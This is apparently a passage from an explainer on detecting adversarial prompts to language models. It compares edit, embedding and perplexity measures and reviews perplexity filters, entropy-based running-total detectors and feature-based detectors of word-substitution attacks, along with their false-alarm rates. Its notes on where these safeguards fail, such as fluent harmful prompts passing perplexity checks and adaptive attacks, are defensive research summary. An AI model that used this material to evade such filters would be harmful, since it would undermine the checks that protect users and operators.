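*Edit distance* counts the characters or words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. It is always a whole number, but even a single edit can produce many different texts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 2.6 million neighbours that differ from it in one token and about 3 trillion that differ in two.

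*Embedding distance* compares the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each of two texts, much like the image features described earlier. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The third candidate is probability under a language model, usually reported as *perplexity*. Higher perplexity means less probable text. Perplexity scores one text without comparing it to another, so it isn't strictly a distance, and two unrelated prompts can have the same score.

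*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example on which the measures disagree. The perplexities come from GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

| Sentence | Characters to edit | Words to edit | Perplexity | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This film is good | – | – | 137 | favourable |
| This film is bad | 3 | 1 | 237 | unfavourable |
| This film is goodd | 1 | 1 | 1,045 | favourable |

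The typing error is closer to the original than the reversed opinion is when counted in characters, and equally close when counted in words. By perplexity, the reversed opinion is much closer. Embeddings may not help either, since "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and often get similar embeddings.

The reversed opinion also breaks the assumption that small changes preserve the true label. Choosing a smaller ε usually avoids this problem with images, but a change to words can't be smaller than one replacement.

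Each attack has its own rule for how close the altered text must be to the original. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites one attack that requires the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts to exceed 0.5, which allows any angle below 60 degrees. A variant of that attack has a stricter rule. The same altered sentence can therefore count as adversarial under one rule and be too far from its original under another.

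Tramèr's theorem still holds for edit distance, which obeys the triangle inequality, so a detector that withstands two edits implies a classifier that withstands one. But a detector that withstands one edit implies only a classifier that is accurate on unaltered text, because no text lies half an edit away. The theorem therefore does not show whether detecting single-word changes is much easier than classifying text correctly despite them.

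There is also less reason to set a budget for text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that limits on image changes were motivated by attacks people can't see, whereas people don't usually check the inputs to a language model. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. This may be more realistic, but it doesn't define a region around a real example that a detector could use.

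The idea of label conflict also needs to change, because a chatbot can give many acceptable replies to the same request. Deciding whether a reply is an error requires a judgement like that of the human panel in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

### Almost every prompt is new

There are about 10^102 possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Most are nonsense, but there are still far more meaningful ones than a training set could contain. *Data Portraits* (2023) compared newly written New York Times text with the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found only isolated matching fragments, never several in a row.

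A detector that rejected every unfamiliar string would therefore reject nearly all legitimate use. Li and colleagues argue that every test input differs from earlier ones in some way, and that the user must decide which differences make it out-of-distribution. A request for a poem might count as out-of-distribution for a customer-service chatbot, but it wouldn't for a general assistant, however unusual the poem.

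A language model can give a high probability to a sentence that was not in its training data, so probability can be used to judge nearness without an exact match. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) uses perplexity as a proxy for the extent to which a prompt occurs "in some form" in the training data. Perplexity is a reasonable proxy for familiarity, but using it to detect adversarial inputs requires the stronger assumption that it is also a proxy for legitimacy.

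### How perplexity works

For a prompt of t tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac1t \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a prompt probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4, so on average each token is as hard to predict as a choice between four equally likely tokens. PixelCNN multiplies its predictions in the same way. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the number of bits per token.

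Adding a misspelled fourth token with a probability of one in 10,000 raises the perplexity to 28. If the same error appears in a 100-token prompt whose other 99 tokens have a perplexity of 4, the whole prompt's perplexity is only 4.3. A typing error therefore raises perplexity far more in a short prompt. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) found that datasets with longer texts tended to have lower perplexity, and attributed much of the difference to length alone.

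Perplexity is the best possible score for one particular alternative. If the other source picks each token at random from a vocabulary of size V, a text of t tokens has probability V^(−t) under that source. The ratio of densities from Bayes' rule is then

$$\frac{V^{-t}}{p(x)} = \left(\frac{\text{PPL}(x)}{V}\right)^t,$$

which, for a given length, rises with perplexity. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes this optimality. It also reports that a small model's perplexity separated real chatbot queries almost perfectly from 128 unnatural strings made by an optimisation program. Such strings aren't uniformly random, but they are apparently close enough for the test to work. The formula gives no such assurance for other sources.

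### What the filters catch, and whom they reject

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compared about 1,400 machine-made prompts containing unnatural strings with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the machine-made ones. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones containing non-English words, mathematics, code or misspellings. For some one-word prompts, such as "ok" and "continue", the calculation gave no value.

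Alon and Kamfonas then trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. This greatly reduced the false alarms, because the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were mostly very short and the machine-made prompts were long. On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made prompts.

Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded requests. Across five models, the filter stopped 99% to 100% of prompts with machine-made strings. It also rejected an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the model. A version that checked ten tokens at a time rejected 8.9%. They call rejecting about one in ten legitimate queries "untenable" and suggest passing suspicious prompts to further checks instead of discarding them.

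That suggestion looks sensible because attacks may be rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contains such a string and the filter catches them all, then with a false alarm rate of 6.3%, more than 98% of the prompts it rejects are legitimate.

Perplexity filters can still flag ordinary text. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter handled 88% of ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge prompts correctly, which implies about 12% false alarms. The paper's own safeguard and an established safety classifier each handled 98% correctly.

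False alarms also affect some users more than others. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranked 14 programming languages by perplexity and found that Java, Go, C# and PHP had the lowest, while Shell, Perl, R, Ruby and C had the highest. A filter with a single perplexity threshold is therefore more likely to turn away someone asking for help with Perl than someone asking about Java.

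A simpler filter has a similar problem with human languages. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, have single tokens for common strings but must break unfamiliar ones into short pieces. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) therefore flags prompts with too few characters per token. This filter distinguished natural from unnatural English prompts with over 99% accuracy, but it did much worse on ordinary Chinese and Arabic and needed a second tokenizer to recognise such scripts.

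Harmful prompts written in fluent language are not improbable text, so probability alone does not identify them.

Improbable text in computer logs isn't necessarily malicious either. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) assumes that attacks produce log entries with different vocabulary, syntax and context from normal ones, and flags entries with high perplexity. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses nearly the same score on simulated records of employees' activity, but cautions that a high score means only that the model predicts the text poorly. An employee starting a new project could produce such a record as easily as one stealing files.

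### Looking for a change within one prompt

A prompt has one advantage over a photograph: its tokens come in order. A detector can compare later tokens with earlier ones, or with text that the defender wrote. This gives the detector something like the batch of inputs that a two-sample test needs.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use this idea. At each token, they measure the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many continuations seem plausible. They compare it with the typical entropy over the *system prompt*, the fixed instructions that the chatbot's operator places before each user's message. If Z_t is the standardised difference at token t, the detector keeps a running total,

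$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t),$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With differences of 1, −2, 1, 1 and 1, the total goes 1, 0, 1, 2, 3. A single surprising token soon cancels out, but a lasting shift accumulates.

The test used 1,012 adversarial prompts and 1,012 ordinary ones, half of them from a multilingual collection. The ordinary prompts were chosen to have perplexities similar to those of many of the adversarial ones, so perplexity over the whole prompt was bound to do badly, and its AUROC was 0.46 to 0.51 across six language models. The best filter that checked short stretches of text reached 0.77 to 0.91, and the running total reached 0.82 to 0.91.

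Most of the gain seems to come from accumulating evidence, and little from using entropy. A running total of how improbable each token was had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a running total based on entropy, on the one model where both were tried.

The entropy detector still raises many false alarms. The reported scores for that model imply that, at its main setting, it flagged roughly one in five of the ordinary prompts, while the best short-stretch filter flagged about two in five. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic might trigger fewer alarms. But Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that legitimate prompts unlike those used for calibration could trigger the detector, and that an adaptive attack might weaken it. The method also looks only for a change partway through a prompt, so it has little to detect if the text is consistent throughout.

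### Word substitutions and features

The closest counterpart to an altered photograph is a sentence in which an attacker has replaced a few words with near-synonyms to change a classifier's answer. The altered sentence has an original, and the original's label should still apply after the change.

Yoo and colleagues built a detector for this from a classifier's features. They fit a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class and reject texts with a low density, much as detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance do for images. The models they used compute 768 features, and the variance in some directions can be as low as about 10^(−12). A deviation of 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance. A few outliers in the training data can also distort the fitted curve.

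They deal with the first problem by using kernel PCA to keep only the combinations of features that vary most. For the second, they fit the curve only to the most tightly clustered part of the data. Neither step needs examples of attacks.

Yoo and colleagues tested it on film reviews, restaurant reviews and news headlines, with four kinds of attack and two language models. It had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations. GPT-2's perplexity was a much weaker signal. On one set of film reviews, with a classifier based on the language model BERT, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. This makes sense because a good synonym leaves a sentence fluent but can still move its features away from what is normal for the predicted class.

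None of these attacks took account of the detector, so the comparison is better evidence of which signal is useful than of security.

### A classifier that accepts other datasets

A model's confidence is no more reliable for text than for images. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from sources such as fiction and conversations. The model had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and it was 96.3% accurate on test data. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples, then gave the model pairs from SNLI, a dataset of image captions, and QNLI, a dataset drawn from questions about Wikipedia articles.

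According to the main text of their paper, the model accepted over 95% of the SNLI inputs and over 92% of the QNLI inputs. The appendix agrees for SNLI, with 95.0% to 95.7% depending on how they measured confidence, but gives only 82.6% to 88.4% for QNLI. Even by the lower figures, the detector accepted most of the QNLI inputs. It was useless for SNLI, since it accepted those inputs about as often as the model's own data.

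The two failures aren't equally serious. SNLI has the same task in a different style, so the model may well have been right to answer many of those inputs. QNLI has a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and none of the model's three labels is meant for it. A confident answer there is a mistake even if both sentences are ordinary English.
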